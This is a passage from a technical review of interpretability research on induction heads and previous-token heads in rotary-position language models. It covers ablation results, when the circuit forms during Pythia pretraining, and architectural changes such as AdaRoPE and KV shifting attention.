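To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. Induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss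 between the 50th and the 500th token, at least in models with more than 345 million parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with earlier work mainly to this difference in measures. But it can't explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. The overlap between the two kinds of head may explain part of that disagreement, and the tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the labels "Foo" and "Bar" appear in the prompt, so a head can answer by copying one of them. In Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, the target answer is not in the prompt, so an induction head can't copy it. Induction heads can therefore be essential for tasks with labels in the prompt and nearly irrelevant to the others. Neither study tested previous-token heads.

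### Copying tokens and copying words

Verbatim copying doesn't always depend on the induction heads that the random-token test detects. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) found two kinds of copying head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even when the word spans several tokens.

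They identified both kinds of head by their effect on the output. For token heads, they ran the model on a repeated random sequence and on a version with different tokens in the first half, which left nothing to match. They then copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much the probability of the correct next token rose. For concept heads, the sequence continued with a multi-token word, and they measured the probability of the word's second token, which is one token beyond the one the model was predicting. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying information about the whole word.

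Token heads and concept heads overlap little and attend to different tokens. Llama-2 splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". A tag holding only the preceding token can explain why token heads attend to "window", but not why concept heads attend to "ane", because "ane" follows "p" rather than the word before "windowpane". The keys of concept heads must therefore contain information from further back. Feucht and colleagues didn't trace how it gets there.

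They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with average outputs. In Llama-2, removing token heads destroyed the copying of random tokens but did not affect translation, synonyms or antonyms. Removing concept heads harmed those three tasks without affecting random-token copying. The model could still copy lists of English words after either removal, because either kind of head can do it.

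With 32 token heads removed, about 3% of the total, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. It wrote "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines" and moved a phrase. Llama-3, asked to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it as a list comprehension. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b when token heads were removed. Pythia is the only one of the four models that leaves most coordinates unrotated, but it was also trained on far less text (0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion or more), so its less clear separation is weak evidence about the effect of rotation.

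### Matching more than one preceding token

The few-shot tasks of Crosbie and Shutova require more than a one-token match. Each example ends with a colon and a label, so matching only the colon would not distinguish "Foo" from "Bar".

Some heads do use more context. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a line of Shakespeare repeated seven times and examined the induction heads in layer 15. One head attended mostly to the latest copy, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. The preference for the first copy doesn't fit the idea that attention to a match simply fades with distance. When they scrambled the words of the third copy, two heads almost stopped attending to it. They recorded attention but didn't ablate anything.

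In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this ability more systematically. They took several fixed orderings of the same random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and built sequences by repeating these orderings in random order. Since c precedes a in the second ordering and b in the third, the model has to identify the current ordering to predict what follows c. The main experiments used four orderings of eight tokens, each repeated eight times.

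Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from context. Some induction heads in later layers came to favor the successor from the correct ordering, while those in earlier layers did not. When Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance accuracy and the largest lost most of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

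The difference between early and late heads also appears in ordinary text. One prompt mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and stops after "San" in a sentence about which city the writer liked after seeing the Alamo. A head in layer 19 of the 1.5B model attended more to "Antonio", while one in layer 2 attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". The pattern held on average over 16 such sentences, each tried in two orders.

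Previous-token heads could supply the wider context if several work in sequence. In the sequence a b c, the first head writes "preceded by a" at the position of b. A second head, in a later layer, attends from c to b and can copy both the token b and the information about a, so the position of c then carries information about two preceding tokens. Some heads instead attend to several preceding tokens at once, as head 8 in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B does.

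### Why the counts and effects are hard to compare

Researchers use different scores and cutoffs to decide which heads count as induction heads. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) counts every head with a score of at least 0.3, which gives 15 of 336 heads, 13 of 384 and 20 of 784 in three code models. A top-2% rule would select about 7, 8 and 16 heads in the same models. Li and colleagues require a positive copying score in addition to prefix matching, while Crosbie and Shutova argue that prefix matching is enough.

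Papers also differ in how they scale the score. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj et al., 2025) divides the attention on correct matches by all the attention in the sequence. The induction heads in one of its GPT-2 models average only 0.05 after training, which would mean almost no induction on the usual scale. The paper classifies a head as an induction head if its attention at offsets from −10 to +10 around the earlier copy peaks at the token right after that copy. About 7 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass by chance, and 4 passed before training.

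The methods of intervention differ too.

| Work | Heads selected | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Saldaña Ulloa | Highest-scoring head | Output set to zero |
| Saanum and colleagues | Heads whose attention matches an ideal induction pattern | Output set to zero |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Top 1% or 3% by attention | Output replaced by its average |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Top 1% to 20% by attention, with and without function-vector heads | Output replaced by its average |
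| Feucht and colleagues | Top heads by effect on the output | Output replaced by its average |

Whether an ablation replaces a head's output with zero or with its average can change which head looks important. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* looks for the head behind one induction-related feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing it with its average raised the activity by 7%. A head never outputs exactly zero in normal operation, so zeroing it can disturb later computation in ways unrelated to its function. Using the average keeps whatever the head always contributes and removes only what varies. This result covers one feature in one layer, but it is a reason to distrust single-head results obtained only by zeroing.

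Because heads can be redundant, replacing them one at a time can understate how much they matter as a group. *Solution or Skeleton?* measured how finished or unfinished code nearby influences what a model writes. In two models, replacing the outputs of 19 relevant heads together had 1.41 and 1.53 times the summed effect of replacing them one at a time, though the ratio was 1.00 in the third. The head with the largest effect in each model had an induction score of 0.00, so the random-token test can miss heads that matter for this behavior.

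Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, complicates the study of K-composition. *Weight Patching* (2026) replaces only the query and output weights of individual heads, because replacing W_K or W_V would change the whole group. This leaves out the key weights, through which an induction head would read the previous-token tag. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing each query head's output instead of its weights. That paper uses TransformerLens, which keeps a separate copy of the key weights for each query head, so an experimenter could also change one induction head's keys without affecting the rest of the group.

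### Finding the head and verifying the circuit

If a head has a high prefix-matching score and removing it hurts the model's performance, this shows that the model has an induction head and uses it. To verify the two-head circuit, researchers also need to test the connection from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys. Path patching can isolate that connection, but researchers have used it on induction heads without testing this step.

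Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits across Pythia models. In one task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used path patching to measure three steps of the circuit, working back from the output. The earliest step runs from induction heads and duplicate-token heads to the heads that stop the model from repeating "John". The heads they had identified generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step. These measurements confirm that later heads use the output of induction heads, but they do not test whether previous-token heads provide the induction heads' keys. Larger models also tended to use more heads for the same roles, which makes this connection harder to test one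 head at a time.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* traces a route from three previous-token heads to head 7 in layer 39 of Gemma-2 9B, on sums whose answers are all one too high. The later head reads their information through its values, so they affect what it copies from the earlier answers, not where it attends. Replacing the outputs of six heads of this later kind with those from ordinary sums cut accuracy from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to giving the normal answers. The circuit resembles induction and contains both kinds of head, but ordinary induction needs the previous-token heads to affect where the later heads attend, and this result doesn't verify that link. In the tiny rotary model of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, the previous-token heads had almost all their effect through attention.

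Saanum and colleagues removed head 4 in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which attends to the previous token, and measured the attention of an induction head in the next layer on 84 sequences. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token before, which suggests that the removed head was not the only source of the previous-token tag. However, the induction head almost completely lost the ability to choose the token from the correct ordering.

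Saanum and colleagues conclude that the previous-token head passes on wider context. That fits with several such heads working in sequence, with others supplying the basic tag. Qwen models have many candidates, as Cheng and colleagues' search of the 7B version showed. Removing the previous-token head may affect the induction head's queries as well as its keys. To compare contexts, the induction head needs the current token's context in its query and the earlier token's context in its key, and the removal takes away both.

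In a broader version of the experiment, Saanum and colleagues trained probes to tell from a head's output whether the current ordering was the same as the one before, and removed every head where the probe was more than 85% accurate. This impaired both prediction and the induction heads' choice of context much more than removing random heads did. The result held in the three Qwen2.5 models and in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. This version has the same ambiguity, because the probe selects heads by the information they carry, so the removed heads needn't be previous-token heads. The experiments show that induction heads in several rotary families depend on earlier heads to choose among possible matches, but the source of the basic one-token match in these models remains untested.

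## When the circuit appears during pretraining

If previous-token heads supply the keys of induction heads, they should form no later than the induction heads do. Researchers can check this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, which has 154 public checkpoints per model. Tigges and colleagues list them as step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. Much of the circuit forms between step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (2.1 billion), where there are no checkpoints.

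### The abrupt change found in 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token. This drop was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't compose two heads, showed none of these changes.

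Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so the coincidence is weaker evidence there. They also note that a third development, such as learning to pass information between layers, could have caused both changes. Their small models did not use RoPE, so the abrupt change can happen without it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a modified model in which each key is a learned blend of the token's own key and the previous token's key, so a single head can match on the preceding token. With this change, in-context learning developed even in one-layer models, and deeper models developed it earlier than their unmodified versions did. Having to form a previous-token head therefore seems to be part of what delays induction.

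### Pythia between steps 256 and 1,000

Li followed Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m through 22 checkpoints each. Up to about 0.5 billion tokens (step 256), the heads look like random matrices. Previous-token attention is about 0.01, the median D is 0.61 (the value expected by chance), and the sine part holds half of the rotary weight.

The previous-token head then forms quickly. In both models, the head that takes this role gives the previous token 37% of its attention at step 512 and 95% at step 1,000. Induction, in-context learning and the K-composition score between this head and the later induction heads all rise over the same period, but previous-token attention starts rising first.

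A third Pythia model, Pythia 1B, fits this order. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured a head's selectivity, which is how many times more attention it gives the correct token than it gives other tokens on average. The head that becomes the strongest induction head has a selectivity of 3.9 at step 512. By step 1,000, the best induction head reaches 125. Induction has therefore barely begun in this model around step 512, when previous-token attention is well under way in the two smaller models.

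The rotational signature, which marks the strongest previous-token heads in finished rotary models, does not appear before the behavior. At step 512, the head that will become the previous-token head already gives the previous token over a third of its attention, but its sine share exceeds that of only 3 to 4% of the heads in its model. By step 1,000, its sine share is in the top 10%. The low early rank probably means little, since the shares have hardly moved from their starting value by step 512, and even at the end of training this head's share is only 0.578. Still, nobody could have used the signature to pick out the head in advance, a question Li had registered before looking at the data.

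Much of the contrast in D between previous-token heads and other heads develops later, between 4 and 300 billion tokens, as the median D across all heads falls while that of the previous-token heads stays steady. Li describes this signature as a result of the heads' function.

Two models with one training run each could be unusual. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) provides broader evidence, covering nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It measures attention to the previous token on ordinary English stories. This attention rose sharply between steps 512 and 2,000. A single curve fitted to the training step explains 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all seeds and sizes. In larger models, attention started rising somewhat earlier, rose faster and peaked higher.

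The location of these heads varied much more from seed to seed, as the location of induction heads did in the random-weight runs of *What Survives the Reset*. The time at which the heads form is far easier to predict than their location.

### Heads that change roles later

Yin and Steinhardt compared eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 and function-vector heads near step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many of the function-vector heads had first been induction heads, and no heads made the reverse change. The induction scores of these heads rose along with those of other induction heads, then declined as their function-vector scores grew.

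Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another possibility they consider is that these heads do several jobs at once, which would spread out their attention and lower their induction scores. They lean toward the first explanation, but they didn't test whether function-vector heads would still form if induction heads were removed during training.

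Xu compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu does not name the position scheme of the last two but describes them as Llama-style, which suggests that they rotate every coordinate, unlike Pythia. In the table, a head counts as an induction head at a selectivity of 50 or more, and as a previous-token head or attention sink at 30 or more.

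| Milestone, in tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint studied | 2 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
| At least half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

The figures in the second row are upper limits on formation times, so they don't show that induction forms later in fully rotary models. The main Pythia series skips from step 512 to step 3,000, but the selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, from a separate calibration in the same paper, shows that Pythia 1B had a strong induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, much like the smaller Pythia models. OLMoE already had its induction heads at the first public checkpoint.

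In OLMo, too, the figure for induction is earlier than the one for previous-token heads, at 23 billion tokens versus 117 billion. This may not contradict the expected order, in which previous-token heads come first, because the previous-token row covers thirty heads and an induction circuit can work with one.

Sinks could give a model its landmark for absolute position, so it matters whether they form before the induction heads. In OLMo, Xu's test already finds three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, when hardly any of the 256 heads counts as a sink. By 264 billion tokens, 70% of the heads do. Induction in OLMo therefore didn't require many sinks, as expected if the induction heads match on token identity. Weaker attention to the first token could still have carried some position information before sinks were common. In Pythia, the first sinks and the three induction heads appear at the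 same sampled checkpoint, so their order is unknown.

The induction heads keep changing after the circuit forms. Xu found that, in all three models, about a third of the heads that appeared in either the first or the final induction circuit appeared in both. In Pythia, removing three early induction heads just after the circuit formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, those heads had become attention sinks, and removing them no longer lowered accuracy.

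One OLMoE head instead became a duplicate-token head, and its induction selectivity fell from 156 to 1. Removing it at the end of pretraining still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss for a model that gets under 5% right on this task. Xu explains this by treating duplicate detection as a step of the induction circuit. It is a step in the pointer route, but K-composition doesn't need a duplicate-token head. The result might therefore hint at a second route in OLMoE, or the head might only help the prediction in some other way, since Xu didn't trace what it passes on.

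### Predicting the time from the training settings

Token counts for different models are hard to compare because the batch size has a large effect. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured it by training 50-million-parameter models, and some larger ones, with many combinations of batch size and context length. They fitted three straight segments to each model's best prefix-matching score over time and took the end of the flat first segment as the point of emergence. With B sequences per update and C tokens per sequence, the number of updates before emergence is about

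U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62).

With larger batches, induction heads thus appear after fewer updates. But each update processes BC tokens (batch size times context length), so the number of tokens needed, e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38, increases with batch size. Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986 across 35 models, and including model size does not improve the prediction. Trott did find a small effect of model size on previous-token heads, but it falls within a period of training that Pythia's checkpoints are barely frequent enough to resolve.

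Of the 35 models, 29 follow GPT-2's design, with learned position vectors, and six are Pythias, which use partial RoPE. All six Pythias were trained with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, which is more tokens per update than any of the other models used, so the regression can't separate any effect of partial RoPE from that of very large batches. For these settings the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens, which is compatible with the Pythia training histories.

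One way to check whether including the Pythia models skewed the formula is to use a fit without them. Aoyama and colleagues made such a fit when testing random seeds, using six configurations of their own models. It predicts that the circuit emerges in Pythia at about 330 updates, close to the original estimate, but this is an extrapolation because Pythia's updates are four times larger than any in the refit.

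The formula can also be checked against a model outside the study, the fully rotary model in *What Survives the Reset*, which trained on only 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. For this model, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 39 million tokens. When training started from random weights, they formed between about 21 and 42 million tokens, tens of times sooner than in Pythia. The formula accounts for most of that difference, even though it has no term for the position scheme.

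These comparisons make it unlikely that RoPE changes the timing by a factor of ten. A factor of two would be easy to miss, because the models also differ in data, tokenizer and depth, and the formula is accurate only to within a factor of two at best when applied to a new model.

Whether induction heads form also depends on how often and how predictably tokens repeat in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences with controlled frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability, how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. When the frequency was 10%, induction heads formed at a reliability of 30% or more, but not at 10% or 20%. When the reliability was 10%, they didn't form at any frequency. In a separate test on natural text, more repetition made the induction heads stronger but didn't significantly change when they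 emerged. All of these models used learned position vectors, so the thresholds may differ under RoPE.

### What the checkpoints can put in order

Pythia's checkpoints show that previous-token attention begins before induction is strong, and that function-vector heads appear much later. The signature, the K-composition score and most of the induction score all rise between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so we can't tell which rises first. Extra checkpoints from a new training run could settle the order, and would take little compute because the gap covers less than 1% of Pythia's training.

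The choice of measure can also create an apparent delay. In one of Aoyama and colleagues' models, accuracy at completing repeated pairs rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. The average rank of the correct token improved at the same time as the score, but accuracy includes only cases where the correct token is ranked first, so a token can rise from 50,257th to second without changing it.

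Even if the previous-token head clearly forms before the induction heads, that order doesn't show that they depend on it. K-composition requires this order, but the previous-token head could also form first because it is easier to learn, with the induction heads getting their keys elsewhere. The blended-key experiment is better evidence because Olsson and colleagues changed the previous-token step, and the timing of induction changed too.

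None of these studies isolates the effect of RoPE on when the circuit appears. Every Pythia model uses the same partial rotation, and no version of Pythia with another position scheme exists. OLMo and Pythia probably differ in how much of each head they rotate, but they also differ in training data and checkpoint spacing. Measuring the effect of rotation requires models that differ only in position scheme.

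## Models trained with the position scheme or copying route changed

Several groups have trained small models that differ only in their position scheme or in a constraint on their attention. In other experiments, the position scheme stays the same and the model gets a new way to copy.

### Blocking one route in a two-layer model

Li trained attention-only models with two layers, four heads per layer and 32 coordinates per head. Each training sequence has its own random rule that assigns every token a successor. The next token follows the rule 90% of the time and is random otherwise. To predict it, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed, because it can't memorize a rule that changes with every sequence and attending a fixed number of tokens back doesn't help.

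Some models used learned absolute position vectors and others used RoPE. In some runs, a penalty pushed W_Qᵀ W_K to be symmetric, so that swapping two tokens would leave their unrotated score unchanged. In others, a penalty removed the sine part of the rotary score, the part that distinguishes one token back from one token ahead. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Position scheme | Constraint | Steps until the circuit formed |
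|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | 600 |
| Learned absolute | Symmetric W_Qᵀ W_K | 1,740 (2.9 times as many) |
| RoPE | None | 940 |
| RoPE | Sine part suppressed | About 1,300 (1.4 times) |
| RoPE | Symmetric W_Qᵀ W_K | About 1,560 (1.7 times) |

Every constraint delayed the circuit, but all the models still developed strong previous-token and induction heads and reached about the lowest loss the task allows.

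A model trained under the penalty can form a previous-token head without the sine part by choosing different amplitudes from those in the earlier example head, whose peak moved to the current token when that part was deleted. For example, the query and key could point in opposite directions in the fastest pair, with amplitude −0.4, and in the same direction in the second fastest, with amplitude 1. At base 10,000, the total is 0.600 at offset 0, 0.630 at offset 1 and 0.598 at offset 2, so the previous token scores higher than the tokens on either side of it. These two pairs alone would score offset 10 even higher, at about 1.13, so other pairs would have to cancel that peak. Li's trained heads may combine the pairs differently, but their scores peaked one token back with only 0.5% of their rotary weight in the sine part.

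The symmetry penalty left RoPE's sine part intact because W_Qᵀ W_K describes only the comparison at offset 0. The previous-token head in these models had an almost perfectly symmetric matrix, but it still had 52% of its rotary weight in the sine part and favored the same offsets as an unconstrained head.

Absolute position vectors offer no such way around the penalty. The quick solution links each position's vector only to the one before it, but the penalty rules out one-way links, so the small models were slow to find a symmetric solution instead. The length of this delay surprised Li most. With far more training, GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo apparently reach the same kind of symmetric solution.

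### Why heavy ablation damage does not show necessity

Deleting the sine part of L5H2 badly damaged induction in Pythia-410m, yet Li's small models learned induction with almost no sine part. These results are compatible because an ablation changes one head after the rest of the model has adapted to it. The later heads read the tags where L5H2 writes them, and their weights stay fixed when the tags become unreliable. A model trained without the sine part can develop another previous-token head, and its induction heads can learn to read from it.

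The delay in retraining partly reflects how hard the alternative is to find, but it also depends on how the experimenter imposes the constraint. Li reports from a companion study that guiding absolute-position models toward the symmetric solution, instead of penalizing the usual one, reduced the delay from 2.9 times to 1.3 times.

No one has repeated this experiment at the scale of Pythia or Llama. A large model has more heads that could take over, but it also has to learn much more than one copying rule, so losing the sine part could hurt performance less or more than in this experiment.

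### Whether RoPE makes the circuit harder to learn

RoPE models took about 57% longer than absolute-position models in Li's unconstrained runs. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, also found a disadvantage for RoPE. They trained two-layer transformers with the normalization and activation function of recent language models. A typical prompt has eight labeled items followed by one for the model to label. The test uses unfamiliar classes or reassigns the labels of familiar ones, so the model has to find the answer in the prompt.

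The previous-token and induction patterns were clear in the model with learned absolute vectors but fainter in the model with RoPE, which was also less accurate. ALiBi did about as well as RoPE, and a model with both absolute vectors and RoPE fell between the absolute-only and RoPE-only models. The gap narrowed as the training data became more varied, and with eight labeled items all four schemes could reach near-perfect accuracy. The model with RoPE could therefore still learn the circuit, but it needed more varied data.

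Huang and colleagues suggest that RoPE "lacks the discrete, offset-based cues of absolute encodings", which is strange because RoPE provides offsets directly and absolute vectors don't. The lack of a constant direction in the inputs may be a better explanation. The item and label vectors in these experiments come from Gaussian distributions centered on zero, so they have no common component, and no MLP comes before the first attention layer to add one. A rotary head in that layer would have difficulty forming the same query and key for every token, whereas absolute vectors let a head ignore content and match positions. Adding one fixed coordinate to every input, as Wendler did in his hand-built head, would test this explanation.

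Sequence length may matter too. Eight labeled items and a query make only 17 tokens, so an absolute-position model has few separate links to learn. In Wang and Sato's experiment with 256 tokens, the relative encoding, which wasn't RoPE, did better.

Anyone applying results from other small models to RoPE should therefore first check which position scheme those models used. The two-layer model of Singh and colleagues used RoPE. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) used learned absolute position vectors, and the first-layer weights of its trained model link each position to the one before it. The paper also analyzes a simplified model in which each item has a random position vector and its label has a transformed copy of that vector. It calls the transformation a rotation, but the transformation is one fixed matrix applied to position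 vectors, whereas RoPE rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position.

Three learned numbers are enough for induction in this simplified model. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the query match the item retrieved by the label, and the third outputs the label. Muşat and colleagues prove that, when only these three numbers can change, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. The circuit is K-composition, but this time may grow at a different rate under RoPE, where the head can learn one set of phases for all positions.

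Large rotary models may still have the circuit, even though its patterns were faint in Huang and colleagues' small models. When they disabled the five strongest previous-token heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which handles images and text, accuracy on an image-labeling task fell from 74% to 65%. Disabling the five strongest induction heads lowered it to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The test had only 50 questions, so the first drop amounts to four or five answers.

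### Tasks that need position and tasks that need content

Previous-token and induction heads require different things from rotation. When keys move to different positions, a positional head's scores stay with the positions, while a symbolic head's scores move with the keys. If the keys at two earlier positions are swapped, a head that is both positional and symbolic must keep the two scores in place and also swap them, which is possible only if the scores are equal. This holds for any two earlier positions, so a head can be both only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score.

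Urrutia and colleagues extended this to heads that follow the two rules only approximately. For each rule, they average the squared error in the scores over all reorderings of the keys. The variance of the scores can't exceed the sum of these two averages, so a head that nearly satisfies both rules has nearly uniform attention. The result applies to one input at a time, and the same head can be positional on one prompt and symbolic on another.

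They also trained their one-head, one-pair models at different rotation speeds on the position-lookup task and on a retrieval task, where the model returns the number attached to the symbol named by the last token. Models with slow pairs did poorly on position lookup, and models with fast pairs did poorly on retrieval. Because only the speed changed, these results support the claim that positional and symbolic attention need different speeds more strongly than the correlations in trained language models do.

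Accuracy also depended on where the answer was in the prompt. It was lowest for answers in the middle when the pair was too slow for position lookup, and highest there when the pair was too fast for retrieval. The retrieval result would be expected if training had set the phases so that the match was strongest at a medium distance.

Another task is closer to induction. The symbol appears at least twice with different numbers, and the model must return its latest number. A purely positional or purely symbolic head can't solve this, because the model needs content to find the symbol and position to choose between its occurrences. Models with one rotary pair failed, but models with one unrotated pair and one that rotated slowly enough succeeded. In effect, the unrotated pair finds the occurrences and the slow pair favors the nearer one, so the two pairs together act as a small version of partial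 RoPE. Each token already contains both a symbol and its number, so the task tests the matching step of induction without the previous-token step.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) followed this up with rotary models that had 12 layers and one head per layer. In the number task, each number points back that many tokens, to a letter or another number, and the model must follow the numbers until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed positional heads to follow the numbers and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers.

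The models were trained on sequences of about 16 tokens. With irrelevant tokens added at the beginning, the letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, while the number model could handle almost no extra length.

A calculation for a head with one rotary pair helps explain the difference. Let every query and key have length 1. In the positional solution, n positions become n directions around a circle, and at least two of these must lie within 2π/n of each other. The gap between the best and second-best scores can therefore be at most

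1 − cos(2π/n) ≤ 2π²/n²,

or 0.077 at 16 tokens and 0.002 at 100. In the symbolic solution, the letters are spaced evenly around the circle, at an angle ω, and rotation by θ per token uses up some of that space. The gap is then at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ). With eight letters and a speed of 0.0027 radians per token, the average that Urrutia and colleagues measured in one layer of the letter model, this is 0.26 at 16 tokens and 0.13 at 100.

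By the same formula, the symbolic gap would disappear at about 290 tokens, but the trained model still worked at 850. Its heads have many pairs, some of them slower, so the formula explains the direction of the difference better than it explains the lengths at which models fail.

The number model's failure doesn't imply that previous-token heads fail in long texts. A previous-token head always uses the same offset, and it can combine several fast pairs to rule out distant near-ties. The induction head's match is symbolic, and symbolic attention held up best in these experiments.

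### Letting each head learn its speeds

Standard RoPE gives every head the same rotation speeds, although a previous-token head depends mainly on the fast pairs and an induction head on the slow ones. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets each head learn the speed of each of its pairs. It also gives each head a learned score multiplier that can grow with the length of the text. The table gives the loss after training on 100 billion tokens; lower is better.

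| Model | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE | Partial RoPE | AdaRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama design, 430M | 2.740 | 2.671 | 2.692 | 2.686 | 2.663 |
| Qwen3 design with gated attention, 430M | 2.724 | 2.679 | 2.671 | 2.659 | 2.656 |
| Llama design, 1.3B | 2.491 | 2.451 | 2.452 | 2.444 | 2.442 |
| OLMoE design, 2.7B | 2.798 | 2.735 | 2.725 | 2.718 | 2.717 |

AdaRoPE has the lowest loss in every row, but in three of the four models partial RoPE comes within 0.003 of it. Leaving some coordinates unrotated, without learning any speeds, therefore seems to give most of the improvement over RoPE in those models. In the 430M Llama model, forcing all heads to share one set of learned speeds raised the loss from 2.663 to 2.685, close to RoPE's 2.692. Removing the multipliers instead raised it to 2.683, so the gain in that model isn't due to the learned speeds alone.

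Deeper layers learned slower speeds on average, which fits the general pattern that position-based heads are more common in early layers and content-based heads in later ones. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the circuit, because loss can't show whether induction heads formed sooner or matched better over long distances.

Separate rotation speeds also help when extending a trained model to longer texts, which engineers often do by slowing the rotation. If they slow every pair fourfold without changing the weights, the previous-token head's keys are still rotated ahead by the angle that one token used to cover. Covering that angle now takes four tokens, so the head attends four tokens back. Slowing only the pairs used for long-range matching avoids this.

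Wang and colleagues tuned only the speeds and multipliers of Llama-3-8B, using 100 documents. At 64,000 tokens, eight times the model's original limit, the tuned model scored 52% on a long-context benchmark, compared with 13% for the model with YaRN, a common extension method that makes the same adjustment in every head.

### Giving each head the previous token's key

Instead of changing the position scheme, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, built the previous-token step into attention itself. Each head blends the key and value at position n with those at position n − 1:

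k̂ₙ = α₁kₙ + α₂kₙ₋₁,  v̂ₙ = β₁vₙ + β₂vₙ₋₁.

The four coefficients are learned. If α₂ and β₁ are 1 and the others are 0, position 3 in "a b c a b" has the key of b and the value of c. A single head can then use the query from the second b to attend to position 3 and copy c. Olsson and colleagues had blended only the keys.

On random sequences with repeated tokens, a one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. An ordinary one-layer model could hardly learn it. An ordinary four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one, so forming the previous-token tag seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of depth. The ordinary two-layer model did very poorly when the residual stream had only eight coordinates. It has to fit both the current and previous tokens into that small residual stream, whereas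 the shifted key never enters it.

In language models trained from scratch, the change raised the average benchmark score from 36.5 to 38.6 at 2.9 billion parameters and from 38.1 to 38.8 at 19 billion. Each comparison used one run per model, but in a shorter test at 1.5 billion parameters the modified model had lower training loss with all five random seeds.

Better induction may not explain the whole gain. The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 sets of keys and values. About 32 should start out favoring the previous token's key and the current token's value, which is the arrangement induction needs. After training, only 17 did, while another 102 took their key and value mainly from the same token. A few good induction heads may be enough to produce the gain, or the blending may help in other ways.

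With the shift, a model no longer needs a constant direction and fast pairs to locate the previous token, but if it uses RoPE, its queries must still match the shifted keys after rotation.

### Adding a copying route at the output

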